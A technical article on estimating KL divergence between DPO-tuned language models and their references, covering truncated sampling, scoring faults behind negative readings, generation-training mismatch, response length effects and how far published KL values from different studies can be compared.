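Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens at each step. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p. Both set the other tokens' probabilities to zero and rescale the kept tokens' probabilities to sum to 1.

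Suppose the policy gives tokens A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.07 and 0.03, and the reference model gives them 0.50, 0.05, 0.40 and 0.05. With k = 2 or p = 0.85, the policy keeps A and B, while the reference model keeps A and C. The result depends on where the script applies the truncation:

| Sampling | Policy scored | Reference model scored | Result (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | Full | 0.510 |
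| Truncated | Full | Full | 0.719 |
| Truncated | Truncated | Full | 0.824 |
| Truncated | Truncated | Truncated to its own set | Infinite |
| Truncated | Truncated | Truncated to the policy's set | 0.226 |

The KL becomes infinite because the truncated policy produces B a third of the time and the truncated reference model never does. A single such token in any sampled response makes the average infinite. If one token in 1,000 fell outside the reference model's set, 18% of 200-token responses would contain at least one, and practically every sample of 256 responses would give an infinite average. Amini and colleagues assume a finite KL throughout their analysis, so their guarantees do not cover this case.

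*Stale but Stable* (2026) describes a fix for training in which the trainer removes the same tokens that the sampler removed. Removing those tokens from both models gives the finite value in the last row, but this would be a poor measure of drift because it ignores the probability mass that tuning moved away from C. The paper's own experiments switch truncation off instead.

The estimator k3 has an additional problem with truncated text. Its correction term, π_ref/π − 1, averages zero only if the policy can produce everything that the reference model can. With the truncated policy and the full reference model, the ratio π_ref/π averages 0.55 instead of 1, so k3 gives 0.374 nats where the true value is 0.824. A larger sample does not remove this bias, because the truncated policy gives the missing tokens a probability of exactly zero.

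The second row of the table, with truncated sampling and full scoring, is the usual mistake. If m is the total probability that the policy gives to the kept tokens, then at each step

mean log-ratio = KL(truncated policy‖π_ref) + log m

The divergence can't be negative, so the mean log-ratio can't be lower than log m. In the example, m is 0.9, so log m is −0.105 and the mean log-ratio is 0.824 − 0.105 = 0.719. Under top-p sampling, m is at least p, so with p = 0.95 the expected reading can't fall below −0.051 nats per token, or −10.3 nats for 200 tokens. A reading well below that must have another cause. Top-k sampling has no such limit, because the k most likely tokens may hold only a small part of the probability.

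Even mild truncation has a substantial effect. Wang, Steeves and Liu sampled from a 2-billion-parameter model with k = 20 and p = 0.95, and the kept tokens held 99% of the probability on average. At that rate log m is about −0.01 per token, or −10 nats for a 1,000-token response. Truncation also excludes most of the responses the policy would otherwise produce. If truncation keeps 99% of the probability at every step, only 13% of the policy's untruncated 200-token responses consist entirely of kept tokens.

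Forward KL has the same weakness when the samples come from a truncated reference model. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) analyzes a related estimate based on top-p samples from a fixed reference model. It separates the error due to having few samples from the error due to the difference between the truncated distribution and the one used for scoring. Only the first error shrinks as the number of samples grows.

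### Rules about when a response may end

Some scripts set a minimum length, which prevents the sampler from choosing the end-of-sequence token before the response reaches that length. This truncation removes only that token, so the same formula applies, with m as the policy's probability of continuing.

Suppose tuning has made the policy stop early. At some step it gives the end token a probability of 0.9, the reference model gives it 0.1, and the models agree on the relative probabilities of all other tokens. The true KL at this step is 1.76 nats. If the sampler has to continue, every token it can choose has a log-ratio of log(0.1/0.9), or −2.2 nats. Ten such steps would contribute −22 nats. Speed tests that ignore the end token can distort the estimate even more, because they force both models to keep generating long after they would have stopped.

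Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* lists minimum-length rules among the causes of negative KL, but it describes a policy that gives the end token a very low probability. That policy's readings can't be far below zero, because m in the formula above is close to 1. Large negative readings can occur when the policy gives the end token a high probability. The FAQ's explanation of top-k fits the arithmetic better. Tuning can flatten the distribution, so that the kept tokens are less likely under the policy than under the reference model.

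The FAQ recommends sampling with no minimum length and with top-k and top-p switched off. Its list of settings omits temperature, which a measurement script should also set to 1.

### As trained or as deployed

Measuring KL at temperature 1 uses the distribution in the DPO objective, which operators can't change without changing the weights. It also makes results comparable between models deployed with different settings. The case for measuring at deployment settings is that users see only what the sampler produces, and a KL at temperature 1 may come largely from unlikely tokens that a deployed model would almost never emit.

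Temperature 1 is the better choice for describing what DPO did to a model. Claims about the variety or behavior of the text users receive require scoring both models at the deployed temperature and reporting τ with the result. A KL estimate at one temperature can't generally be converted to an estimate at the other, because lowering the temperature may raise or lower the KL depending on whether the models prefer the same tokens.

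When both models are deployed with truncated decoding, the KL between them will often be infinite. A researcher can compare the truncated policy with the full reference model instead, but even an untuned model would then show a divergence. In the four-token example, the policy with k = 2 is 0.105 nats away from its own full distribution.

### Readings that stay negative as the sample grows

Chance can produce a negative average when the true KL is small, but a larger sample removes it. An average that stays negative as the sample grows comes from a fault in the procedure. If the script sums the right tokens, the identity used above implies that the probabilities entered for the policy fit the sampled text worse than those entered for the reference model.

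In the forum thread *Unstable PPO training*, a user got a KL reading of −5529.82, along with a TRL warning that the generation settings might be wrong. If that figure is an average per response, top-p sampling at 0.95 could have produced it only with responses of more than 100,000 tokens. The same run had an average probability ratio of about 2 × 10¹⁵ between the updated policy and the one that generated the responses. This ratio should be close to 1, so a scoring fault or a collapsed policy is a more likely cause than mild truncation.

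Stale samples are a common cause of persistently negative readings. To save time, a researcher may sample responses once from an early checkpoint and score them with later checkpoints. *A Comedy of Estimators* reports that none of the KL configurations it studies is unbiased when the sampling policy differs from the one being trained.

In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) tracked this error in reinforcement learning runs where every response was sampled from the initial weights. On a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the log-ratio between the trained and initial models averaged −0.15 nats per token by step 11. On a smaller model, the log-ratio summed over a response moved away from zero by about 0.7 nats per step. Because the initial model is the reference model here, these readings are the negative of the forward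 KL.

Swapping the models can have three different results. Reversing only the subtraction gives minus the sequence KL. Sampling from the reference model but subtracting in the usual order gives minus the forward KL. Swapping the models in both steps gives the forward KL itself, which is positive and so looks normal.

A faulty mask that counts prompt or padding tokens can also keep the reading negative. The thread *Negative KL-divergence RLHF implementation* singles out padding, because a trained model may come to give padding tokens very low probabilities.

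Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, lowers the reading if it stays active while the policy scores its responses. If it randomly shifts the toy policy's log-odds of A up or down by 0.5, the mean log-ratio falls by 0.020 nats per token, or 2.0 nats per response. The reading for an untuned policy would then be −2.0 instead of zero. Switching the model to evaluation mode removes the problem.

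The input used for scoring can also differ from the one used for generation. Chat models expect a template that marks where each speaker's turn begins, and a policy that generated a response under one template may assign it a low probability under another. If tuning made the policy more sensitive to the template than the reference model is, the reading falls. Li and colleagues note that converting a response's tokens to text and back may also change the token sequence, so they pass the original token IDs to the scoring program.

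The same authors warn against filtering responses by outcome. A script that discards responses that are too long or fail a quality test no longer averages over the policy's distribution, and the sign of the error depends on what it discards.

### When generation and scoring software disagree

Even a script that avoids all these faults may compare two slightly different versions of the policy. Software built for fast generation does its arithmetic in a different order from training software, and often at lower precision, so rounding makes the same weights produce slightly different token probabilities.

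*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares the log-probabilities that vLLM and a training program compute for one sentence with identical 8-billion-parameter weights. They nearly match at most positions, but at one position the two programs assign the highest probability to different tokens. In training batches from a smaller model, the average gap per token was small, but the largest gaps were close to 1 nat. In *Numerical Difference between vLLM logprobs and huggingface logprobs*, a user who compared vLLM with Hugging Face's software found relative errors below 1% at 32-bit precision.

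The size of the mismatch depends on the precision and the type of model. Li and colleagues measured a mismatch of less than 0.001 nats per token when the generation software used 16-bit numbers, and about 0.02 when it used 8-bit numbers. Summed over long responses, the 8-bit error came to 8.9 nats. This error stayed roughly constant during training, while the error from stale samples grew, so plotting the reading over several checkpoints can help tell the two apart.

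*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the errors of an ordinary dense model were consistent with rounding. Mixture-of-experts models had many more extreme errors. These models send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, and a tiny rounding difference can change which ones they use.

Their analysis also shows that the error depends on the token's probability. If the two programs' log-odds for a token differ by ε, and the training program gives it probability p, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 + (1 − p)(e^ε − 1). With ε = 0.5, the log-probability differs by less than 0.01 nats for a token with p = 0.99, but by 0.28 nats for one with p = 0.5. The spread of ε hardly depended on p in their measurements, so the largest log-probability errors will tend to fall on uncertain tokens.

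The mismatch does the most harm when a script takes the policy's log-probabilities from the generation software and the reference model's from the training software. Two identical models would then show a positive KL, or a persistently negative one if the sources were swapped. An error of 8.9 nats would seriously distort a KL of 20 nats, whereas an error of 0.001 nats per token would add only 0.2 nats over a 200-token response.

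A simple remedy is to generate text with the fast program, discard its log-probabilities, and score the text under both models with the same program at the same precision. The text still comes from a slightly different version of the policy than the one being scored, but at 16-bit precision the effect should be small, since *Stale but Stable* reports a KL of around 0.001 between its generation and training software with truncation switched off.

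### Comparing a model with itself

The most useful test is to run the whole script with the policy's weights loaded as both the policy and the reference. Every log-ratio should be zero. PyTorch's documentation shows its k3 function returning zeros for identical log-probabilities, but testing the function alone would miss faults in loading, templates or masks. The script should report the mean and maximum absolute differences as well as the signed average, because positive and negative differences can cancel. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* found that such cancellation kept k1 low during a run that was already failing.

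This test can't detect bad samples. Two copies of one model have a log-ratio of zero on any text, whatever its source. A second test needs only the policy. If the policy drew each token from its own distribution, then the average of −log π(y_t), the token's surprisal, should equal the average entropy of the next-token distributions, apart from sampling error. The table shows the expected results of both tests in the toy example, in nats per 100-token response:

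| Fault | KL reading | Policy compared with itself | Surprisal minus entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Sampled at τ = 3, scored at 1 | −6.6 | 0 | 25.9 |
| Responses from an earlier checkpoint (60% A) | −8.5 | 0 | 27.7 |
| Responses from the reference model | −22.3 | 0 | 41.6 |
| Dropout active when scoring the policy | 17.3 | −2.0 | 2.4 |
| Subtraction reversed | −19.3 | 0 | 0 |

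The surprisal test will usually also detect prompt or padding tokens wrongly included in the sum, which the self-comparison misses if both models use the same faulty mask. Neither test detects a reversed subtraction, but the artificial ten-token input from the section on k1, k2 and k3 does, because the policy's log-probability is higher than the reference's at every token, so k1 must be positive.

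## How sequence KL grows with response length

A script that passes these tests can still report KL as either a sum over each response or an average per token, and the choice can change which of two policies appears further from the reference. Suppose one policy has a sequence KL of 5 nats with 100-token responses, and another has 8 nats with 400-token responses. The second has the larger sum, but its average is only 0.02 nats per token, compared with 0.05 for the first.

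One argument for using the sum is that it appears in the training objective. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) explains that RLHF code applies a KL penalty at every token, and that the expected total of these penalties is the KL over the whole response. *A Comedy of Estimators* also treats sequence-level KL as the intended objective. DPO's derivation starts from the same objective, so beta is the penalty per nat of the sum.

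The case for the average is that a sum mixes how much the models differ at each step with how many steps there are. A policy that writes twice as much can double its sequence KL without differing more from the reference model at any step. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) argues that the DPO loss, which also adds up token log-ratios, has a hidden dependence on length as a result, in addition to any length bias in the data. SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, normalizes by response length to discourage overlong answers, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).

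Verbosity also distorts the per-token average, but in the opposite direction. If a 100-token response has a KL of 5 nats, adding 300 tokens on which the two models agree exactly lowers the average from 0.05 to 0.0125 nats per token, although the policy is no closer to its reference. The sum is therefore the better main figure to report, and the average is a useful supplement.

### When the growth is linear

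The chain rule shows how the sum depends on length. Let s_t be the share of the policy's responses that reach position t, and let d_t be the mean next-token KL at that position among the responses that reach it. Then

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_t s_t · d_t

The shares s_t add up to the mean response length. If d_t has the same value at every position, sequence KL is that value times the mean length, so 0.05 nats per token gives 5 nats at 100 tokens and 20 nats at 400. If most of the drift is in the early tokens, the growth flattens. The table compares three policies that all have a KL of 5 nats at 100 tokens:

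| Next-token KL by position (nats) | 25 tokens | 100 tokens | 400 tokens | 1,600 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 throughout | 1.25 | 5 | 20 | 80 |
| 0.41 for the first 10 tokens, then 0.01 | 4.25 | 5 | 8 | 20 |
| 0.5 for the first 10 tokens, then 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Multiplying the average at 100 tokens by 400 predicts 20 nats for all three policies, which is right only for the first. In the second row, small differences at later positions add up to 15.9 of the 20 nats at 1,600 tokens, although they would look close to zero on a plot.

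### Two averages that share a name

"KL per token" can mean the total over all responses divided by the total number of tokens, or the average of each response's own mean. These differ when responses vary in length. Suppose a 20-token response has a KL of 6 nats and a 500-token response has 10:

| Calculation | Nats per token | Multiplied by the mean length of 260 |
|---|---|---|
| Total KL divided by total tokens | 0.031 | 8 |
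| Average of the two per-response means | 0.16 | 41.6 |

Only the first calculation gives the average sum, 8 nats. The second weights the short and long responses equally, and if the drift is concentrated in early tokens, short responses have the highest means.

The average of per-response means has a worse problem when the code uses k1. Suppose the models differ only in the first token, which decides between a 20-token reply and a 400-token reply. The reference model chooses the long reply 40% of the time and the policy 60%. A short reply then has a log-ratio of −0.405 and a long one has 0.405, so the sequence KL is 0.081 nats. Dividing each log-ratio by the length of its own response before averaging gives

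0.4 × (−0.405/20) + 0.6 × (0.405/400) = −0.0075

Dividing each response's log-ratio by its length and averaging the results gives a negative estimate, and a larger sample will not change that. Tuning made short responses less likely, so their log-ratios are negative, and dividing by a small length gives them the most weight. Summing the exact next-token divergences in each response before dividing by length gives 0.0017, which at least has the right sign. The two estimators have the same expected value for the sum, but not for the per-response mean, because a response's length depends on the tokens sampled. It is safer to sum over all responses and divide once by their total length.

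### Where in the response the drift occurs

*Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on whether real growth under DPO is closer to the first row of the earlier table or the last. The paper compares a Llama-3 model tuned by iterative DPO with the supervised fine-tuned model it started from. For 1,000 instructions from the Alpaca and UltraFeedback datasets, the researchers sampled 1,000 tokens from the DPO model at each position and averaged the log-ratios. At a position with a KL of 0.05 nats, that sample size gives a standard error of about 0.01 nats for one prompt. The KL was high in the early tokens and fell substantially later in the response. The curve was published only as a plot, so readers can't determine precisely what share of the sum comes from the later tokens.

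A second experiment in *Shallow Preference Signals* used the DPO model for the first t tokens and the reference model for the rest. By the chain rule, this hybrid's KL from the reference equals the KL that the DPO model accumulates over its first t tokens. The hybrids achieved a better trade-off between reward and KL than a baseline that blended the two models at every step. A nat of KL from early tokens therefore seems to yield more reward than one from later tokens, but the result does not show that later tokens contribute little KL.

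Safety tuning can concentrate the KL even more heavily at the start of a response. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base models on 330 harmful requests and found much higher KL in the first few tokens than later. However, they measured it along harmful answers that another model had written. The Llama chat model would rarely produce those prefixes, since it opens 96.1% of its own answers to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The per-token values show where tuning changed the model's predictions on that text, but their sum is not the sequence KL. Only the first token's value is unaffected, because it depends on the prompt alone.

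Reinforcement learning for mathematics also leaves most positions nearly unchanged. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by a team at Alibaba, compared two tuned versions of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with the base model, using the tuned models' own answers to competition problems. Divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions in one version and more than 98% in the other. Average divergence was highest near the start, fell in the middle and rose slightly at the end, where models format the answer and stop. But in individual responses, large differences appeared sporadically throughout. A version trained by supervised fine-tuning had raised divergence along the whole response.

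The study used Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL that can't exceed 0.69 nats, so its curves compress the largest differences. It also plotted position as a fraction of response length, so the curves don't show how fast sequence KL grows with length. If short and long responses had the same curve, sequence KL would be proportional to length, however steeply the curve fell.

Per-token KL doesn't have to peak at the start of a response. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains models to assess a conversation before producing a token that commits them to a decision. The divergence between its safety-aligned model and an unaligned counterpart was spread over the assessment, peaked around the decision token and then faded. Both models differed sharply from the base model at the first token and stayed different throughout. A policy's sequence KL can therefore level off against one reference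 and keep growing against another, so researchers have to measure the per-token profile for the pair of models they are comparing.

### Longer responses after DPO

DPO itself tends to increase response length. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models on a dialogue dataset and a summarization dataset. Preferred responses were only slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in the first dataset and 37.9 against 35.2 in the second. Yet the DPO models wrote answers about twice as long on average. The researchers attribute this to extrapolation, in which the policy learns a weak preference for length from the data and applies it to responses far longer than typical training examples.

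When preference tuning makes responses longer, the extra tokens add more to the sequence KL than the change in stopping probability does. Suppose the reference model ends its response with probability 1/100 at each step and the policy with probability 1/200, and the models otherwise agree. The mean length doubles from 100 to 200 tokens, but the sequence KL is only 0.31 nats. If differences in word choice also contribute 0.05 nats at each step, the additional 100 tokens add about 5 nats.

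In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026) applied DPO to a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Its mean response length rose from 1,388 to 2,064 tokens on a set of difficult Russian prompts, and from 308 to 384 on prompts from their company's own traffic. If KL per token stayed constant, these increases alone would raise sequence KL by 49% and 25%. Rebalancing the training data toward shorter preferred answers reduced the means only to 2,010 and 375.

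KL and response length often rise together, but neither is a good proxy for the other. In a dialogue run that Park and colleagues followed for two epochs, responses almost doubled in length within the first tenth of an epoch, and both length and KL kept rising afterward. A second run, which used DPO with a length penalty, finished with less than 40% of the first run's KL and a little over half its response length, so its KL per token was also lower. Across all their runs, KL and length were only weakly correlated. Length-penalized models with a beta of 0.05 wrote responses about as long as those of standard models with a beta of 0.5, but had significantly higher KL.

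*A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* found a similarly loose connection between response length and KL. At their best settings, SimPO and a length-normalized version of DPO produced shorter responses and lower KL than standard DPO. Over a wider range of settings, standard DPO had the lower KL, because many of its runs learned little beyond the starting model.

### Regressing the log-ratio on length

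Another approach asks how well the length of a response predicts its log-ratio. Rafailov and colleagues, in their study of overoptimization, fitted

log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) = γ|y| + ε

to responses that each model wrote for held-out prompts. Here |y| is the response's length in tokens, γ is a slope in nats per token, and ε is the remainder. They fitted a separate regression for every model size and checkpoint and compared the values of R², the share of the variation in log-ratios that length explains. R² was clearly higher for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model than for the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter ones. At every size, it was also higher when the policy had moved only a small distance from its reference. They suggest that a model with little capacity, or little room to move, relies more on simple features such as length.

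R² can be substantial even if tuning had no effect on length, so it does not measure how much of the sequence KL is due to length. In the earlier version of the toy example where lengths vary at random, with a standard deviation of 20 tokens, length explains 33% of the variation because longer responses contain more terms. Park and colleagues found that length explained 30–46% of the variation in implicit reward on their policies' own samples. That range alone is weak evidence that the models had learned to favor length. The contrast with the dataset responses, where they found little or no correlation, is more informative.

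The pattern across KL budgets is also hard to explain by simple addition. If drift is the same at every token, the variance due to length is d²V, where d is the KL per token and V is the variance of the lengths. The remaining variance is roughly 2dM, where M is the mean length. So

R² ≈ dV / (dV + 2M)

which falls as the drift gets smaller. With a tenth of the drift per token, the 33% in the toy example would drop to about 4%. Rafailov and colleagues found the reverse, which supports their view that length is among the first things a policy learns to exploit.

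### Cutting responses short

Researchers usually cap the number of tokens a model may generate. Park and colleagues used a cap of 512, and the training runs in *A Comedy of Estimators* used 1,024. As explained earlier, the KL over truncated responses can't exceed the KL over complete ones. The two are equal if the models agree everywhere beyond the cap.

How much the cap removes depends on the profile and on how long the policy's responses are. The next table assumes a constant 0.05 nats per token and an equal chance of stopping at every step:

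| Mean length without a cap | KL, no cap | KL, cap of 512 | KL, cap of 128 | Responses cut at 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 28% |
| 200 tokens | 10.0 | 9.2 | 4.7 | 53% |

If the two rows are an early and a late checkpoint of one DPO run, the true KL doubles between them, but the estimate with a 128-token cap rises by only 31%. A tight cap therefore leaves out drift that comes from longer responses, and leaves out more of it as the run continues.

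Averaging per token does not remove the problem. In the second profile in the earlier table, where the first 10 tokens hold most of the drift, 400-token responses average 0.02 nats per token. Cutting them off at 100 tokens raises the average to 0.05. A cap can therefore lower the sum and raise the average for the same policy.

### What to report with the number

A useful report gives the summed KL with its confidence interval, the mean response length, the length cap, and the share of responses cut off at the cap. For the 200-token policy in the last table, the figures would be 9.2 nats, a mean length of 185 tokens, and 8% of responses cut off at 512 tokens. Readers can divide 9.2 by 185 to get the per-token KL, 0.05 nats, so there is no need to choose between reporting the sum and the average, or to guess which average the code computed.

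A plot of KL by token position adds the most information. The script already has a value for each token, so it only has to average these values across responses at each position instead of summing them along each response. Exact next-token divergences work best here because k1 is noisy at single positions. With 256 responses and a KL of 0.05 nats at a position, k1 has a standard error of about 0.02 nats, or 40% of the value. Averaging over blocks of 20 positions reduces that to about 9%.

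A plot of per-token KL by position should also show the share of responses that reach each position, because later positions include only the longer responses. Suppose half of the prompts get 50-token answers with a KL of 0.02 nats per token, and the other half get 400-token answers with 0.06. The average is 0.04 for the first 50 positions and 0.06 after that. The curve jumps even though per-token KL is constant within each response. Plotting short and long responses separately would show this.

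If the same policy's responses were capped at t tokens, its sequence KL would be the sum, over the first t positions, of the curve's value multiplied by the share of responses that reach that position. A researcher who sampled up to 512 tokens can therefore calculate the KL for a 128-token cap and compare it with the result of a study that used that cap, without generating new responses.

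## Which reported KL numbers from DPO runs can be compared

Two published KL values are directly comparable if both policies started from the same reference model and the researchers used the same prompts, sampling settings and length cap. In practice, such values nearly always come from the same study. Arithmetic can remove a few of the differences between studies, but most require a new measurement. Few papers publish a curve of KL by token position, so readers usually have only a figure and a short appendix to work from.

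### How four studies measured KL

The table below covers four studies of DPO and two related losses. IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss that has a fixed target margin, and SLiC uses a hinge loss, which has no effect once the margin is large enough.

| | Rafailov and colleagues, DPO paper | Rafailov and colleagues, overoptimization study | *Understanding the performance gap* | Amini and colleagues |
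|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | GPT-2-large, DPO | Pythia 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B; DPO, IPO and SLiC | T5 with 770 million parameters, IPO | GPT-2, DPO |
| Reference | Same model fine-tuned on IMDb reviews | Each size fine-tuned on Reddit summaries | Same model fine-tuned on all responses from four datasets | Public GPT-2 model fine-tuned on IMDb |
| Task | Positive movie reviews | Summaries of Reddit posts | Summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness, general chat | Positive movie reviews |
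| Beta | 0.05, 0.1, 1, 5 | Seven values | 0.1, 0.5, 1 | Not stated |
| Direction | Reverse | Reverse | Reverse, but with an inverted formula | Reverse |
| Estimator | Per-step KLs; exact or sampled not stated | Not stated | Exact next-token sum | k1, exact sum and others |
| Sum or mean | Sum | Sum, by its definition | Sum | Sum |
| Temperature | Not stated for KL | 1.0 | Not stated with the estimator | Not stated for the DPO model |
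| Length cap | Not stated | 512 tokens | Not stated with the estimator | Not stated |
| Prompts and responses | Test prompts, number not stated | 256 held-out prompts; responses per prompt not stated | 256 training prompts, one response each | 512 evaluation prompts, 4,000 responses each |
| KL values | Plot only | Plots only | Plots only | 6.76 nats |

The KL values given in the text of the DPO paper (3, 6, 9 and 12) are targets that the researchers set for PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm they compared with DPO, rather than measured results. The word "budget" can also refer to either a setting or a measurement. In the overoptimization study, Rafailov and colleagues describe their seven betas as representing different KL budgets, whereas *Understanding the performance gap* uses the word for the measured divergence.

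*Understanding the performance gap* defines KL as the average of log(π_ref/π) over the policy's responses, which would make every value negative. The inverted ratio is probably a misprint that did not affect the plots, because the estimator in the appendix sums ordinary next-token divergences. Read literally, the estimator starts with the distribution after the first response token and so omits the first token's divergence, which can be among the largest. This may only be an indexing convention, for example if position zero holds a start marker.

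The length caps are also unclear. The 128 tokens in the same paper are the target length for supervised fine-tuning and preference-model training, so they do not show where generation stopped when the researchers measured KL. The overoptimization study gives a "max length" of 512 but does not specify whether this includes the prompt. If it does, a long Reddit post could use up much of the limit.

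More recent papers also use KL to compare training methods. In *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on the preferred responses in a dialogue dataset from Anthropic, then compared variants of DPO by their trade-off between KL and win rate. Nguyen and colleagues likewise judge a training method by how well it uses a given amount of KL. Such comparisons are sound when all the methods share a reference model and an evaluation procedure, but they don't make KL values from different papers comparable.

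### The values that appear as numbers

Of the studies discussed so far, three print values precise enough to quote:

| Study | Policy | KL as published |
|---|---|---|
| Amini and colleagues | GPT-2, movie reviews | 6.76 nats per response |
| Song and colleagues | 1.4 billion parameters, Reddit summaries | 44.9 nats per response; 27.1 with an explicit KL penalty |
| Song and colleagues | 2.8 billion parameters, Reddit summaries | 69.0 nats per response |
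| Kruzhilov | 4-billion-parameter Qwen | 0.54 to 0.83 per token, depending on beta |

Kruzhilov's figures are much smaller than the others because they are averages per token. Dividing the sums from Song and colleagues by 53 tokens, their length cap, gives lower limits for KL per token of 0.85 for the model with 44.9 nats, 0.51 for the one with 27.1 and 1.30 for the larger model. Per token, the two sets of figures are similar in size.

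Similar per-token KLs wouldn't establish that the Qwen model drifted about as far as the summarization models, because they had different references, tasks and training data. A per-token average also depends on how the tokenizer splits text. If one tokenizer divides a response into 100 tokens and another divides it into 80, a KL of 10 nats is 0.1 nats per token in the first case and 0.125 in the second.

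### Comparisons within one study

The KL values for the two smaller models that Song and colleagues trained differ by 17.8 nats. We can safely compare these values because both models started from the same reference model and the researchers evaluated them in the same way.

Amini and colleagues make a similar comparison among models trained with reinforcement learning. They trained 18 models using a gradient based on k1 and 18 using one based on exact next-token sums, then plotted reward against KL. The exact-sum method produced 76% of the models on the frontier (those that no other model beat on both measures) and 95% of the frontier models with a KL below 5. This result doesn't depend on what a KL of 5 would mean in another experiment, because both groups are plotted on the same KL axis.

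*Understanding the performance gap* compares training on a fixed dataset with training on fresh samples from the policy. At the same KL, the policies trained on fresh samples generally won more often. The researchers tried several learning rates, betas and training lengths for the fixed-dataset runs but only one configuration for the fresh-sample runs. This gave the fixed-dataset method more chances at a good result at each KL, so the difference in tuning does not explain its lower performance.

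Even within one study, KL values plotted on the same axis may be measured against different reference models. In the overoptimization study, Rafailov and colleagues found that the 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL than the larger models under the same settings. Each of the three model sizes had its own reference model, so the result means that the small model moved further from its own reference than the larger models moved from theirs. It does not compare the three models' distances from a common reference.

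Equal KL values do not imply similar policies either. In the toy example, a policy that produces A with probability 0.8 and another that produces it with probability 0.2 are each 19.3 nats from the reference model over 100 tokens, but 83 nats from each other.

### Differences that arithmetic can remove

Some published values need only a change of unit or scale. The table gives the steps for converting them to sequence KL in nats:

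| Published value | Conversion | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| KL in bits | Multiply by 0.693 | None |
| Square root of KL | Square it | The researchers averaged KL over prompts before taking the root |
| KL per token | Multiply by the mean response length | The average is total KL divided by total tokens |
| Separate KLs for several groups of prompts | Average them, weighted by each group's share of the prompts | All groups have the same reference model and settings |

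An unlabeled value is probably in nats, because the logarithm functions in the usual software use base e.

The condition on square roots matters when KL varies across prompts. If two prompts have KLs of 4 and 36 nats, their mean is 20 nats, and its square root is 4.47. Averaging the roots instead gives 4, or 16 nats when squared. Squaring also magnifies errors in reading a plot. If a reader places a point between 4.4 and 4.6 on a square-root axis, its KL is between 19.4 and 21.2 nats.

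Weighting by group helps when two studies use different mixtures of the same kinds of prompts. Suppose a policy has a KL of 10 nats on requests for help and 30 on harmful requests. A study with equal numbers of each would report an average of 20 nats, while one with 80% requests for help would report 14. If the first study publishes the KL for each group, readers can recalculate its average using the second study's mixture.

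A change of length cap is also possible to handle, but only with the curve by token position described in the previous section.

### Differences that need a new measurement

A different reference model has the largest potential to mislead, because the two references may look almost interchangeable. For references π_1 and π_2,

KL(π‖π_2) = KL(π‖π_1) + E_π[log π_1(y|x) − log π_2(y|x)]

The last term is an average over the policy's own responses. It cannot be determined from either published KL value or from the KL between the two references.

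Suppose the toy policy's reference produces A with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5. Over 100 tokens, the KL between the two references is only 2.0 nats, but the policy's KL falls from 19.3 nats to 9.2. The policy produces A so often that a small difference in the references' probabilities for A changes its KL a lot. Anyone who has the policy's responses and both reference models can calculate the correction with one extra scoring pass.

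Some methods change the reference during training. TR-DPO, which Lee and colleagues compare with their own method, periodically replaces the reference with the current policy. Suppose the toy policy's share of A rises from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and the reference is reset to the current policy after each of the first two steps. The final policy's KL from the latest reference is 2.6 nats, and the KLs of the three steps add up to 6.7 nats, but its KL from the original model is 19.3 nats. Anyone reporting such a run has to specify which reference they used, and the original model is the natural choice for comparisons with ordinary DPO.

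KL numbers measured on different prompts are easier to compare if the prompts are random samples from the same source, because the difference in prompts then adds only sampling error. Training and held-out prompts are different populations, though, and *Understanding the performance gap* measures KL on training prompts while the overoptimization study uses held-out ones. A policy may behave differently on prompts it saw during training, and no general rule predicts by how much.

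No formula converts reverse KL to forward KL, or a KL at one temperature to a KL at another. Forward and reverse KL nearly agree when the policy has drifted very little from the reference. If the toy policy produced A with probability 0.55, both would be about 0.50 nats over 100 tokens.

### Why matching beta does not help

Comparing runs with the same beta does not always avoid these problems, even when the losses have the same name. The IPO loss in the overoptimization study is lowest when the difference in log-ratios between the preferred and rejected responses is 1/beta, or 10 nats at a beta of 0.1. The version in the appendix of *Understanding the performance gap* has a target of half that, 5 nats. The main text of the same paper gives the target as beta/2, or 0.05 nats, but its description of a larger beta as stronger regularization fits the appendix version instead.

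Beta can also change during a run. Lee and colleagues propose a method that checks, for each preference pair, whether a slightly higher or lower beta would separate the two responses better. It uses the adjusted value for that pair, then carries the batch average forward to the next step. With adjustments of about 1% per step, a run that began at 0.1 and always moved down would reach 0.037 after 100 steps, so the starting beta would poorly describe the resulting policy.

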